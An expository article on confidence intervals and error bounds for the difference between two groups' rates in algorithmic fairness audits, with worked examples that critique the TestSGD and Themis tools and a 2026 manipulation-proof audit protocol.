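# Confidence bounds on the difference between two groups' rates in fairness audits, and how they compare with hypothesis tests

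## Why a fairness gap is a difference of two estimates

A fairness audit examines whether a decision system treats groups of people differently. The system may be a credit model that approves or refuses loans, or a tool that scores defendants for risk, and the auditor may be a regulator, an outside researcher or the company that runs the system. In many audits, the auditor calculates how often the system gives the favourable decision to members of each of two groups, then subtracts one rate from the other. If the system approves 40% of men and 30% of women, the difference is 10 percentage points, and the auditor has to judge whether that is too large.

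Auditors seldom see every decision a system has made or would make, so both percentages usually come from samples, and a second pair of samples would give somewhat different percentages. A difference of 10 points may reflect a real difference in treatment, chance in who was sampled, or both. Confidence intervals and hypothesis tests are the two standard statistical tools for telling these apart. In *TESTSGD*, which describes a method for finding hidden group discrimination in neural networks, Zhang and Wang (2022) wrote that hypothesis testing is "not straightforward" to adopt here because the fairness score is a difference between two estimates. Whether they were right depends on how the errors of the two estimates combine.

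### Rate, gap and tolerance

The *rates* $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the true shares of groups 1 and 2 that receive the decision under audit. The *gap* is $D = p_1 - p_2$, and its sign shows which group receives the decision more often. The *absolute gap*, $|D|$, is its size. Few auditors require exact equality, so they also need a *tolerance*, the largest absolute gap they will accept. Zhang and Wang define a model as fair with respect to a group if the rate inside the group and the rate among everyone outside it differ by no more than a positive constant. This constant is a tolerance, and it has to be chosen because it can't be derived statistically. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, use 10 percentage points when they compare fixed thresholds with their own tests, but they object that a fixed threshold applies equally to a group of 10 people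 and one of 10,000.

Which people count towards a rate depends on the notion of fairness. Two of the best-known notions are these:

- *Demographic parity* compares all members of each group: $\Pr(\text{favourable} \mid \text{group 1}) = \Pr(\text{favourable} \mid \text{group 2})$.
- *Equal opportunity* compares only the qualified members: $\Pr(\text{favourable} \mid \text{group 1, qualified}) = \Pr(\text{favourable} \mid \text{group 2, qualified})$.

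"Qualified" means that the person has the good outcome the system predicts, such as repaying a loan. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed the second notion because they found the first, demographic parity, inadequate. Under demographic parity, a lender may accept qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from another, as long as it accepts the same percentage of each group, but it may not use a perfect predictor of default if default is more common in one group.

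Statistically, the two notions are the same kind of quantity. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (2026) writes both as absolute gaps and gives an empirical version of each, computed from a finite sample. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) treats a family of fairness notions as the equality of two averages that differ only in the condition a person must meet to be included. That condition affects how much data the auditor has. Equal opportunity includes only qualified people, so if a fifth of a group is qualified, a sample of 1,000 people from that group leaves about 200.

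### The error in one rate

An auditor who samples $n$ people from a group and finds $x$ favourable decisions estimates the group's rate as $\hat p = x/n$. The true rate $p$ is fixed but unknown, while the estimate $\hat p$ changes from sample to sample. *meval* (2025), a software toolbox for checking how models perform on subgroups, attaches an interval to every result because the tester wants the population value but has only a small sample.

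Hardt and colleagues treated the quantities they needed as known exactly, reasoning that these "can be estimated to very high accuracy from samples" when groups and outcomes are reasonably well balanced. That is harmless in a paper that defines a criterion. In an audit of a small minority, however, the groups are not balanced, so the auditor has to estimate the size of the error.

It comes from a short calculation. Score each decision 1 if it is favourable and 0 if it is not. The score has mean $p$. It lies $1-p$ above the mean with probability $p$, and $p$ below the mean with probability $1-p$, so its average squared distance from the mean, which is its *variance*, equals

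$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p).$$

Adding up $n$ independent scores multiplies the variance by $n$, and dividing the total by $n$ divides the variance by $n^2$. Hence

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{p(1-p)}{n}.$$

The square root of this is the *standard error*, roughly the typical distance between the estimate and the true rate. For a given sample size, it is largest when the rate is 50%. It shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving it takes four times as many people. Since $p$ is unknown, auditors use $\hat p$ instead.

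In large samples, $\hat p$ approximately follows a normal distribution centred on $p$, and 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre. The usual 95% *confidence interval* is therefore $\hat p$ plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The distance from the estimate to either end is the *margin of error*. The 95% is the *confidence level*, $1-\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the error probability the auditor accepts (here 5%).

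The confidence level describes how often the method's intervals contain the true value over many uses. OpenIntro's *Inference for comparing two proportions*, a textbook chapter, illustrates this with 25 imaginary studies of one population, where 24 of the 25 resulting intervals contain the true value. It is a mistake to say that one published interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value, because that interval either contains it or does not. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) lists this mistake among 25 common ones.

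*Coverage* is the share of repeated samples in which the interval contains the true value, and it may differ from the stated level. An interval with higher coverage than stated is *conservative*. If coverage is lower, the auditor is claiming more certainty than the data support, which can easily happen when the sample is too small for the bell curve to fit well. OpenIntro's rule of thumb is at least ten favourable and ten unfavourable decisions in each group. Even an interval with perfect coverage accounts only for random sampling error. Wang (2026) warns in *A Statistics Primer for Fairness in Machine Learning* that it does not fix a biased sample or a log that someone has already filtered.

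*Fairness Theatre* (2026), an evaluation of fairness corrections in a vendor-controlled early warning system, shows how wide these intervals get and how they widen when a rate is computed only among people who had the outcome. The evaluation includes a group of 42 people of unknown gender. Before any correction, the system gave a positive prediction to 35.7% of them, with a 95% interval from 21% to 50%. Among those who had the outcome, the positive rate was 66.7%, with an interval from 44% to 88%. The published figures are consistent with 15 people out of 42 and 12 out of 18. Going from 42 people to 18 widened the interval from 29 points to 44. The intervals came from resampling the data 5,000 times, but the formula above gives almost the same ones.

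### The error in the gap

The natural estimate of the gap is $\hat D = \hat p_1 - \hat p_2$. Write $e_1$ and $e_2$ for the errors of the two estimated rates. The error of the estimated gap is then $e_1 - e_2$, and its square is

$$(e_1 - e_2)^2 = e_1^2 + e_2^2 - 2e_1e_2.$$

Now average over repeated samples. The first two terms become the two variances. The last term averages to zero if the samples are independent, because an overshoot in one group then carries no information about the direction of the error in the other. What remains is

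$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat D) = \operatorname{Var}(\hat p_1) + \operatorname{Var}(\hat p_2),$$

where each term on the right is $p(1-p)/n$, worked out with that group's own rate and sample size.

When an auditor subtracts one group's estimated rate from the other's, the variances of the two estimates add. Suppose each estimate is independently off by exactly one point, up or down with equal chance. Errors in the same direction cancel and errors in opposite directions add, so the estimated gap is off by −2, 0, 0 or +2 points, each equally often. The mean squared error of the gap is therefore 2, compared with 1 for a single estimate. Its standard error is $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41 points, which is more than the error of one estimate but less than the two errors added together.

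Government statisticians routinely use the same rule. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Comparing ACS Estimates*, a worksheet for users of its American Community Survey, subtracts one estimate from the other and calculates the difference's margin of error as the square root of the sum of the two squared margins of error.

The variance of each group's estimated rate depends on that group's sample size, so a much smaller group will normally contribute nearly all of the error in the gap. If two groups each have a true rate of 30%, and the auditor has data on 10,000 people from the first and 100 from the second, the standard errors of the two estimated rates are 0.46 and 4.58 percentage points, and the standard error of the gap is 4.61. The smaller group accounts for 99% of the gap's variance. Adding 10,000 people from the larger group would reduce the gap's standard error only to 4.59 points, while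 adding 100 from the smaller group would reduce it to 3.27.

Wang gives a less lopsided example, in which a system selects 12 of 40 people in one group (30%) and 80 of 200 in the other (40%). The estimated gap is −10 points with a standard error of 8, so the 95% interval runs from about −26 to +6. These data are compatible with no gap and with a gap of −25 points. Wang's first suggestion is to collect more evidence, and by the standard error formula, adding people to the group of 40 would help most. Audits that combine several attributes, such as race, sex and age band, have this problem in nearly every subgroup, to the point where, according to *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024), the estimates for single groups become meaningless.

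Zhang and Wang had the luxury of choosing their sample sizes, since their method generates its own test inputs by making tiny changes to real records. In their worked example the model predicts whether an adult earns more than 50,000 dollars a year, and its training data are the Census Income records. The first group is white men aged 40 to 59 and the second is everyone else. They drew 1,000 inputs for each and counted how many the model labelled as high earners. (A slip in their text assigns both counts to the second group, but the rates they report leave no doubt about which is which.)

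| | Inputs | Labelled positive | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men aged 40 to 59 | 1,000 | 283 | 28.3% | 1.42 points |
| Everyone else | 1,000 | 91 | 9.1% | 0.91 points |
| Gap | | | 19.2 points | 1.69 points |

The samples are the same size, but the first rate has the larger standard error because 28.3% is closer to 50%. The last figure, the standard error of the gap, is $\sqrt{1.42^2 + 0.91^2}$. The estimated gap is more than eleven standard errors from zero, so chance in sampling is not a plausible explanation for it. It would be harder to tell from these data whether the true gap exceeds a tolerance of, say, 17 points.

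### Why the absolute gap runs high

The estimate $\hat D$ is unbiased, since its errors average to zero over many samples. However, auditors often report $|\hat D|$, which is biased upward when the true gap is near zero. If $D = 0$, the estimate falls below zero as often as above it, but dropping the sign makes the negative results positive, so they no longer cancel the others. If $\hat D$ is normally distributed, the average of $|\hat D|$ is then $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.80, standard errors.

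With 10,000 people in one group and 100 in the other, a system with no gap would show an apparent gap with an average size of 3.7 points. The apparent gap would be larger than 5 points in about 28% of samples, so an auditor who tolerated gaps of up to 5 points and ignored sampling error would wrongly fail the system that often.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, prove the bias in a general form using Jensen's inequality, which here means that the average of an absolute value is at least as large as the absolute value of the average. They study measures that summarise disparities over many groups. One of these, the mean absolute deviation, is half the absolute gap when there are only two groups, so the proof also applies to that gap.

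The bias shrinks quickly as the true gap grows, because fewer sample differences have the wrong sign. It is about 0.17 standard errors when the true gap equals one standard error, and 0.02 when it equals two. In the Census Income example it is negligible. It matters most for small groups, where a standard error can be larger than any gap the auditor hoped to detect. Lum and colleagues point out that in the Adult income dataset, a standard benchmark in this field, some groups defined by race and gender have fewer than 50 members, and many defined by race and ten-year age band have exactly one. An auditor who checks many such groups and reports the largest gap adds further upward bias.

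### What a test asks

An interval gives a range of values for the gap, while a hypothesis test gives a yes-or-no result from the same data. The auditor starts from a *null hypothesis*, such as "the two rates are equal", and rejects it if the data would be surprising were it true. Chugg and colleagues phrase the null hypothesis of an audit as "the model is fair". The *type I error* of a test is its chance of rejecting a true null hypothesis, which in an audit means a false alarm about a fair system. The auditor caps this chance in advance at $\alpha$, often 5%. The *power* of a test is its chance of rejecting a false null hypothesis, and it depends on the size of the true gap and the amount of data. With samples of 40 and 200 people, as in Wang's example, a 5% test would detect a true gap of 10 points in roughly one audit out of four. Ferrara and colleagues found cases in which power is zero.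 If a system turns down 90% of the population, a test at the 5% level can never reject the null hypothesis for a group with fewer than 35 members, even if the system turns down every one of them. So a test may fail to reject because the rates are equal, or only because the group was small. Zhang and Wang used intervals instead of tests, calculating a margin of error for each group's rate and adding the two to get the margin for the gap.

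## Adding the two groups' margins of error

Adding the two groups' margins of error gives a valid margin for the gap between their rates, provided the interval for each group's rate is valid.

### Four intervals for one rate

Statisticians have many formulas for an interval around a single rate. The four below all require independent draws from the group but differ in their other assumptions. The running example is the second group in Zhang and Wang's worked case, where the model labelled 91 of 1,000 inputs positive. The confidence level is 95%, so $\alpha$ is 0.05 and $z$, the number of standard errors either side of the mean that covers 95% of a normal curve, is 1.96.

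The *Wald interval*, named after the statistician Abraham Wald, is the usual textbook interval:

$$\hat p \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

The margin of error relies on two approximations, the normal curve and a standard error calculated from the observed rate $\hat p$. For a count of 91 out of 1,000, the margin of error is 1.78 percentage points, so the interval runs from 7.32% to 10.88%.

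The *Wilson interval*, which dates from 1927, keeps the normal approximation but does without the estimated standard error. It consists of every candidate rate $p$ that satisfies

$$|\hat p - p| \le z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

where the standard error comes from the candidate itself. Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in $p$, and its two solutions are the ends of the interval:

$$\frac{x + z^2/2}{n + z^2} \;\pm\; \frac{z\sqrt{n}}{n+z^2}\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p) + \frac{z^2}{4n}}$$

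Here $x$ is the number of positives. The interval's centre is the rate an auditor would get after adding about two positives and two negatives to the sample, which pulls it slightly towards 50%. In the example, the interval runs from 7.47% to 11.04%.

The *Clopper–Pearson interval* uses exact binomial probabilities instead of the normal curve. The number of positives follows a binomial distribution if each draw is positive with the same probability $p$. The lower end of the interval is the rate at which the probability of 91 or more positives is exactly $\alpha/2$, and the upper end is the rate at which the probability of 91 or fewer is exactly $\alpha/2$. This gives an interval of 7.39% to 11.06%. The method's coverage is never below the stated level, whatever the true rate and the sample size, but it is often above it. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial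 Proportion*, call the interval "wastefully conservative" for anyone who does not insist on that guarantee.

The fourth interval comes from Hoeffding's inequality. The general form, in MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality*, limits how far a sum of independent variables can stray from its expected value when each variable stays within known limits. Decisions scored 0 or 1 stay between 0 and 1, and for their average the inequality becomes

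$$\Pr(|\hat p - p| \ge t) \le 2e^{-2nt^2}.$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to $\alpha$ and solving for $t$ gives the margin of error:

$$t = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2n}}$$

With 1,000 draws the margin is 4.29 points, so the interval runs from 4.81% to 13.39%. The guarantee holds at every sample size, as with Clopper–Pearson. The formula does not contain $\hat p$, so an auditor can calculate the margin before collecting any data. But the same margin has to be wide enough for every rate, including 50%, where the sampling error is largest. In this example it is about 2.4 times the Wald margin.

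| Interval | 91 positives in 1,000 | No positives in 1,000 | Coverage of a 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 7.32% to 10.88% | 0% to 0% | Approximate, and close to zero for extreme rates |
| Wilson | 7.47% to 11.04% | 0% to 0.38% | Approximate |
| Clopper–Pearson | 7.39% to 11.06% | 0% to 0.37% | At least 95% |
| Hoeffding | 4.81% to 13.39% | 0% to 4.29% | At least 95% |

The choice among the first three intervals matters a great deal when there are no positives, but hardly at all when there are 91, because their endpoints then differ by less than 0.2 points.

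### Where the Wald margin collapses

If a sample contains no positives, then $\hat p = 0$, so the product $\hat p(1-\hat p)$ and the Wald margin are both zero. This is true at any sample size and confidence level, so 0 out of 20 and 0 out of 1,000 both give an interval from 0% to 0%. Yet a system with a true rate of 0.1% would produce no positives in about 37% of samples of 1,000. The margin is also zero when every decision in the sample is positive.

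Brown and colleagues point out that for any fixed sample size, the coverage of the Wald interval falls to zero as the true rate approaches 0% or 100%. When the true rate is small enough, almost every sample contains no positives. The interval from such a sample is the single point zero, which misses any true rate above zero.

Fairness audits run into such rates. One of the models that Zhang and Wang tested, which predicts whether law students will pass the bar exam, predicted a pass for 89.7% of Black women and 99.9% of everyone else. For 999 passes out of 1,000, the Wald interval runs from 99.7% to 100.1%, which includes impossible rates above 100%. With one more pass, the margin would be zero. The Wilson interval for 999 passes out of 1,000 runs from 99.44% to 99.98%.

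Milder failures occur well away from the extremes of the sample. When the true rate is 0.5%, Brown and colleagues calculate that a 95% Wald interval has a coverage of 94.5% with 591 draws and 79.2% with 592. Coverage drops this sharply because counts are whole numbers. For a sample with exactly one positive, the upper end of the interval is just above 0.5% when $n$ is 591 and just below it when $n$ is 592. About 15% of samples have exactly one positive, and the extra draw makes all of their intervals miss the true rate. Similar jumps occur at ordinary rates. With 100 draws, coverage is 95.2% at a true rate of 10.6% and 91.1% at a true rate of 10.7%.

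Textbooks try to exclude the bad cases with rules of thumb such as "at least ten positives and ten negatives". Brown and colleagues tested a version of this rule that uses expected counts and found that worst-case coverage is still at most 92.6%, however large the sample. With a minimum of five instead of ten, it is at most 87.5%. For samples of 40 or fewer, they recommend the Wilson interval or a similar Bayesian one. For larger samples, they prefer the Agresti–Coull interval, which adds the two extra positives and two extra negatives and then applies the Wald formula.

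The problem has come up again in the testing of language models, where benchmarks can be small. In one experiment in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), 95% intervals based on the normal approximation contained the true value 92.5% of the time with 100 data points. An auditor who adds the margins for two groups of that size starts with two intervals that each miss the true rate more often than the stated 5%.

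### From two margins to one

Write $m_1$ and $m_2$ for the two groups' margins of error. The argument for adding them has three steps:

1. Suppose that each estimate is within its margin, so that $|\hat p_1 - p_1| \le m_1$ and $|\hat p_2 - p_2| \le m_2$.
2. The error in the estimated gap is the first group's error minus the second's: $\hat D - D = (\hat p_1 - p_1) - (\hat p_2 - p_2)$.
3. By the triangle inequality, the size of a difference between two numbers is at most the sum of their sizes. Therefore

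$$|\hat D - D| \le |\hat p_1 - p_1| + |\hat p_2 - p_2| \le m_1 + m_2.$$

This is the *sum bound*. These steps show, without using probability, that whenever both estimates are within their margins of error, the estimated gap differs from the true gap by at most the sum of the margins. The confidence level of the sum bound therefore depends on how often both estimates are within their margins at once.

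The *union bound* is the rule that the chance of at least one of several errors is at most the sum of their chances. If the first interval misses with probability $\alpha_1$ and the second with probability $\alpha_2$, at least one of them misses with probability at most $\alpha_1 + \alpha_2$. Two 95% intervals therefore give bounds on the gap with at least 90% confidence. This holds even if the two samples are related, for example because the auditor built them from the same set of records.

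If the samples are independent, the auditor can multiply instead. Both intervals contain the true rates with probability

$$(1-\alpha_1)(1-\alpha_2) = 0.95 \times 0.95 = 0.9025,$$

or 90.25%. The extra quarter of a percentage point is $0.05 \times 0.05$, the chance that both intervals miss, which the union bound counts twice.

Both figures are minimums. The true coverage of the sum bound is higher because the estimated gap can be within $m_1 + m_2$ of the true gap even when one group's estimated rate is off by more than its own margin.

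The Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals are not centred on $\hat p$, so they do not have a single margin to add. The same reasoning still applies. If the first rate is between $L_1$ and $U_1$ and the second is between $L_2$ and $U_2$, the gap is smallest when the first rate is at its lower end and the second at its upper end, and largest in the opposite case:

$$L_1 - U_2 \;\le\; D \;\le\; U_1 - L_2$$

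In the Census Income example, 283 of 1,000 white men are positives, which gives a Clopper–Pearson interval of 25.53% to 31.20%. Combined with the interval of 7.39% to 11.06% for everyone else, it puts the difference between 14.5 and 23.8 points. If the draws are independent, this range has at least 90% confidence without relying on a normal approximation. The Wald margins give nearly the same range, from 14.6 to 23.8 points, while the Hoeffding margins give a much wider one, from 10.6 to 27.8 points.

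### The absolute gap

Auditors usually set a tolerance for the absolute gap $|D|$, while the sum bound so far concerns the signed gap $D$. One more inequality connects them:

$$\big|\,|\hat D| - |D|\,\big| \le |\hat D - D|$$

Dropping the signs of two numbers can reduce the distance between them but never increase it. If the true gap is −1 point and the estimate is +3, they are 4 points apart, but their absolute values, 1 and 3, are 2 points apart. If both have the same sign, the distance does not change.

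So the margin $m_1 + m_2$ is also valid for the absolute gap, at the same confidence level. The interval runs from $|\hat D| - (m_1+m_2)$, or zero if that is negative, to $|\hat D| + (m_1+m_2)$. It is valid even though $|\hat D|$ is biased upward, because the inequality holds in every sample and the margin therefore already covers the bias.

### Reaching 95% overall

An auditor who wants 95% confidence in the gap has to allow each rate's interval less than a 5% chance of error. By the union bound, it is enough that $\alpha_1 + \alpha_2 = 0.05$. The obvious choice is to use a 97.5% interval for each group, which raises $z$ on the normal curve from 1.96 to 2.24.

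In the Census Income example, the sum of the two Wald margins then rises from 4.57 points to 5.23. If the auditor uses the independence of the samples, each interval needs a confidence level of $\sqrt{0.95}$, about 97.47%, and the margin is 5.22 points, only a hundredth of a point smaller than with the union bound.

The auditor can also split the 5% error allowance unequally between the groups. For the earlier samples of 10,000 and 100 people, with a true rate of 30% in both groups, an equal split gives a margin of 11.3 points for the gap, nearly all of it from the small group. Allotting 0.5% to the large group and 4.5% to the small one reduces the total to 10.5 points, because the small group's margin shrinks by more than the large group's grows. The auditor must fix the split before seeing the decisions, because an interval chosen for convenience after trying several splits no longer has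 95% confidence.

### How TestSGD uses the sum bound

Zhang and Wang's tool TestSGD estimates the absolute gap in rates between a group defined by a rule, such as white men aged 40 to 59, and everyone else. They call this gap the group fairness score, and they wanted a bound on the estimate's error.

Zhang and Wang object to hypothesis tests in only two sentences, on the grounds that the score is a difference between two estimates. There they cite Wald's 1945 paper on sequential tests, which keep sampling until the evidence is strong enough, and a 1948 paper in which Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that one such test is optimal. They seem to have had sequential tests in mind, and they do not discuss the fixed-sample tests that statisticians routinely use to compare two rates. Instead of a test, they say they use a "conservative error bound on the difference".

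That bound is their Theorem 4.2. In their paper the letter $\delta$ stands for a confidence level, so $\delta$ is $1-\alpha$ in the notation used here. Translated, the theorem assumes that

$$\Pr(|\hat p_1 - p_1| > m_1) < \alpha_1 \quad\text{and}\quad \Pr(|\hat p_2 - p_2| > m_2) < \alpha_2,$$

and concludes that

$$\Pr\big(\big||\hat D| - |D|\big| > m_1 + m_2\big) < 1 - (1-\alpha_1)(1-\alpha_2).$$

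This is the sum bound for independent samples. The published proof has two omissions, both easy to fix. First, it multiplies the two confidence levels, which requires independent samples, but the theorem does not list independence as a condition. Without independence, the union bound gives 90% instead of 90.25%. Second, Zhang and Wang define the score as an absolute gap but treat it as a signed difference in the last step. The inequality for absolute gaps corrects this.

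A more serious limitation is that the theorem assumes each margin achieves its stated confidence level, while TestSGD's Wald margins do so only approximately. In the abstract of the 2023 journal version, Zhang and Wang still describe the score as "guaranteed to be accurate up to an error bound". That is close to true for a group with a rate near 9% and 1,000 samples, but the guarantee fails when every sampled input in a group gets the same label, because the Wald formula then gives a margin of zero.

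Algorithm 2 in the paper turns the theorem into a rule for when to stop sampling:

1. Generate one input that belongs to the group and one that does not, and add them to their respective samples.
2. Repeat until each sample has passed a minimum size.
3. Calculate the two rates and the sum of the two Wald margins,

$$z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p_1(1-\hat p_1)}{n}} + z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p_2(1-\hat p_2)}{n}},$$

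where $n$ is the size of each sample.

4. If the sum is no more than the permitted maximum, stop and return $|\hat p_1 - \hat p_2|$. Otherwise generate another pair of inputs and check again.

In the experiments, the minimum was 1,000 inputs per group, the maximum permitted sum of the margins was 0.05, or 5 percentage points, and $z$ was 1.96. The sum is largest when both rates are 50%, and in that case it falls to 5 points at 1,537 inputs per group. Every run therefore stops between about 1,000 and 1,537 inputs per group. Checking repeatedly and stopping at the first success can affect the confidence level, as can the way the tool generates its inputs.

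In the worked example, the Wald margins are 0.028 for white men aged 40 to 59 and 0.018 for everyone else. Their sum is 0.046, which is below 0.05, so sampling stops at the minimum. Zhang and Wang report a score of 19.2% with 90.25% confidence. The 95% confidence level in their table of settings applies to each rate separately. If they had required 95% confidence for the score itself, the margin at 1,000 inputs would have been 5.23 points, and the tool would have needed about 1,095 inputs per group to reduce it to 5.

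### An estimate above the tolerance

Zhang and Wang calculate a margin of error but use it only to decide when to stop sampling. TestSGD reports discrimination if the estimated score is above the tolerance, regardless of the margin.

Suppose the tolerance is 17 points. The estimate of 19.2 is above it, so the tool would report discrimination. But the interval runs from 14.6 to 23.8 points, and it includes many gaps that the auditor has said are acceptable. A rule that took the margin into account would have three outcomes:

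- If $|\hat D| - (m_1+m_2)$ is above the tolerance, the auditor can conclude that the gap is too large.
- If $|\hat D| + (m_1+m_2)$ is at or below the tolerance, the auditor can conclude that the gap is acceptable.
- If the tolerance lies between these two values, the data do not settle the matter at this confidence level.

Zhang and Wang want "the chance of reporting non-existing discrimination" to be low. Comparing the estimate alone with the tolerance does not achieve this for models near the limit. A model whose true gap equals the tolerance is fair by their definition, yet its estimate will be above the tolerance in about half of all samples, whatever the sample size. If the auditor reports discrimination only when the lower end of the interval exceeds the tolerance, a false alarm requires the estimate to exceed the true gap by more than the whole margin, and the sum bound limits how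 often that can happen.

The stopping rule makes this worse because it does not depend on how close the estimate is to the tolerance. With a tolerance of 17 points and rates like those in the example, the auditor would need a margin of about 2.2 points, which requires roughly 4,300 inputs per group, but TestSGD stops at 1,000. With a tolerance of 5 points, 1,000 inputs are more than enough, since the lower end of the interval is already at 14.6 points.

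The distinction affects some of the published results. One of the eight models classifies film reviews as positive or negative. It labelled 56.0% of reviews containing the words "european" and "young" as positive, compared with 49.4% of the others, a score of 6.6%. At rates this close to 50%, the tool stops when the margin is almost exactly 5 points, so the interval runs from about 1.6 to 11.6. An auditor with a tolerance of 5 points could not say whether this model exceeds it. The highest score for the model trained on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, is 62.4%, well above a 5-point tolerance even after allowing for the margin. Zhang and Wang do not list a tolerance among their experimental settings, and their results table gives the three highest-scoring groups for each model.

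### Themis and the margin that does not carry over

An earlier tool, Themis, shows what goes wrong when the margins are not added. *Fairness Testing* (Galhotra, Brun and Meliou, 2017) introduced Themis, which generates test inputs for decision software and measures how much the software's decisions depend on attributes such as race and gender. One of its measures, the group discrimination score, is the highest rate among the groups minus the lowest. If loan software approves 65% of one group and 23% of the only other group, the score is 42%.

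Themis samples one group at a time. Once it has a minimum number of inputs, it calculates the Wald margin for that group's rate, and it moves on to the next group when the margin is below a limit the user chose. After the last group, it subtracts the lowest rate from the highest. The algorithm's description applies the user's confidence level and margin to this difference, although Themis has checked them only for the individual rates.

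In one experiment, Galhotra and colleagues used a confidence level of 99% and a margin of 0.05, so each estimated rate is within 5 points of the true rate with 99% confidence. For two groups, the sum bound puts the estimated difference within 10 points of the true difference with at least 98% confidence. These margins do not justify claiming that the difference is within 5 points with 99% confidence. If both margins are exactly 5 points and the samples are independent, each rate has a standard error of 1.94 points and the difference has one of 2.75. The estimated difference is then within 5 points of the true difference about 93% of the time, rather than 99%.

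More groups weaken the guarantee further, because all the groups' intervals have to be right at once. If every group's estimated rate is within 5 points of its true rate, the highest estimated rate is within 5 points of the highest true rate, and likewise for the lowest, so the score is still within 10 points of its true value. But five racial categories and two genders make ten groups, and by the union bound, ten 99% intervals guarantee only 90% confidence that all ten are right.

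Themis applies the same stopping rule to its *causal discrimination score*, where the rule is appropriate. This score is the share of inputs for which changing only the chosen attributes, such as a defendant's race, would change the decision. For each input, Themis varies those attributes and records whether the decision changes. The score is therefore a single rate, and the margin of error for that rate is the margin for the score. The rule fails for the group score only because that score is a difference between two groups' rates.

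A user could repair this by asking for half the margin in each group, which takes about four times as many inputs. Or the tool could check the sum of the margins, as TestSGD does, so that a group with a small margin leaves more room for the others. Adding the margins is the real improvement of TestSGD's error bound over that of Themis. For the final decision, both TestSGD and Galhotra and colleagues' Themis compare the estimated score directly with the user's threshold, without using the margin.

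### The sum bound in a 2026 proof

Researchers still use the sum bound when they need a guarantee that holds for every sample size. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, August 2026) deals with companies that recognise an auditor's queries and change their answers to look fair. In its protocol, the company first commits to its decisions on a large candidate set of cases. The auditor then checks a random sample, using cryptography to hide which cases are in it. A dishonest company can't adjust only the sampled cases, so it has to reduce the gap across the whole candidate set. The size of that reduction depends on how much the gap in a random sample can differ from the gap in the full set.

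The proof follows the same route as the derivation above, with Hoeffding's inequality for the single rates. Let $\hat D$ be the gap in the sample, $D$ the gap in the candidate set and $m$ the margin for the gap. By the triangle inequality, $|\hat D - D|$ can reach $m$ only if at least one group's rate is off by $m/2$ or more. Godinot and colleagues thus divide the allowed error equally between the groups. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of such an error to $2e^{-2n(m/2)^2}$ for a group with $n$ sampled members, and it remains valid when the auditor samples without replacement. The union bound adds the two chances. Using the smaller sample size, $n_{\min}$, for both groups gives

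$$\Pr(|\hat D - D| \ge m) \le 4e^{-m^2 n_{\min}/2}.$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to $\alpha$ and solving gives the margin:

$$m = \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(4/\alpha)}{n_{\min}}}$$

(Their paper uses $\delta$ for the error probability, the opposite of its meaning in Zhang and Wang's.) With 1,000 people sampled from each group and 95% confidence, the margin is 9.4 points. In the Census Income example, the two Wald margins at the same confidence level add up to 5.2 points.

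Giving both groups the same allowance makes the margin of error unnecessarily wide when one sample is much smaller. With samples of 10,000 and 100, the formula gives a margin of 29.6 points, the same as for two samples of 100. In an appendix, Godinot and colleagues derive a tighter version that divides the error probability equally instead, so each group gets $\alpha/2$ and a margin based on its own sample size. The margin for the gap is the sum of the two, which is 16.3 points for the same samples. They also add a correction for finite populations, since a sample that includes much of the candidate set can't differ from it by much. If the auditor samples half of each group, the correction reduces the margin by almost 30%.

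In experiments by Godinot and colleagues, these margins are large compared with the gaps that auditors look for. They tested seven combinations of dataset and protected attribute, each time setting the tolerance to half of the model's gap and assuming a company that wants an 80% chance of passing. To guarantee that chance, the company must reduce its gap in the candidate set to the tolerance minus the margin, which is impossible if the margin is larger than the tolerance. They note that this happens in some of their settings. Based on the sample sizes they publish, it happens in all seven, with margins from 4.4 to 15.1 points and tolerances from 0.4 to 8.2. With the tighter version from the appendix, the margin is below the tolerance only in the comparison by race in the COMPAS data, where the margin is 6.8 points and the tolerance is 8.2.

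## What the sum bound costs, and tighter intervals

The sum bound allows for both estimates being off by their full margins in opposite directions. This seldom happens with independent samples, so adding the margins gives a wider interval than necessary.

With independent samples, the margin for the gap follows the square-root rule that the Census Bureau uses:

$$m = \sqrt{m_1^2 + m_2^2}$$

*A Cautionary Note on the Use of Error Bars* (Lanzante, 2005) explains the difference to climate scientists with a right triangle, an analogy from *On judging the significance of differences by examining the overlap between confidence intervals* (Schenker and Gentleman, 2001). If the two shorter sides have lengths $m_1$ and $m_2$, the length of the longest side is the margin for the gap. The sum bound is the total length of the two shorter sides, $m_1 + m_2$, which is never less than the length of the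 longest side.

The square of the ratio between the two is

$$\frac{(m_1+m_2)^2}{m_1^2+m_2^2} = 1 + \frac{2m_1m_2}{m_1^2+m_2^2}.$$

The last fraction is at most 1, because $(m_1-m_2)^2$ can't be negative, and it equals 1 only when the margins are equal. So the sum bound is between 1 and $\sqrt 2$ times the combined margin, an overstatement of up to 41%. In the Census Income example, the margins are 2.79 and 1.78 points, which add up to 4.57 but combine to 3.31, a factor of 1.38. With samples of 10,000 and 100 and rates of 30%, the sum is 9.9 points and the combined margin is 9.0. The overstatement is therefore small in an audit of a small minority, where nearly all the error comes from one group, and largest in a balanced audit.

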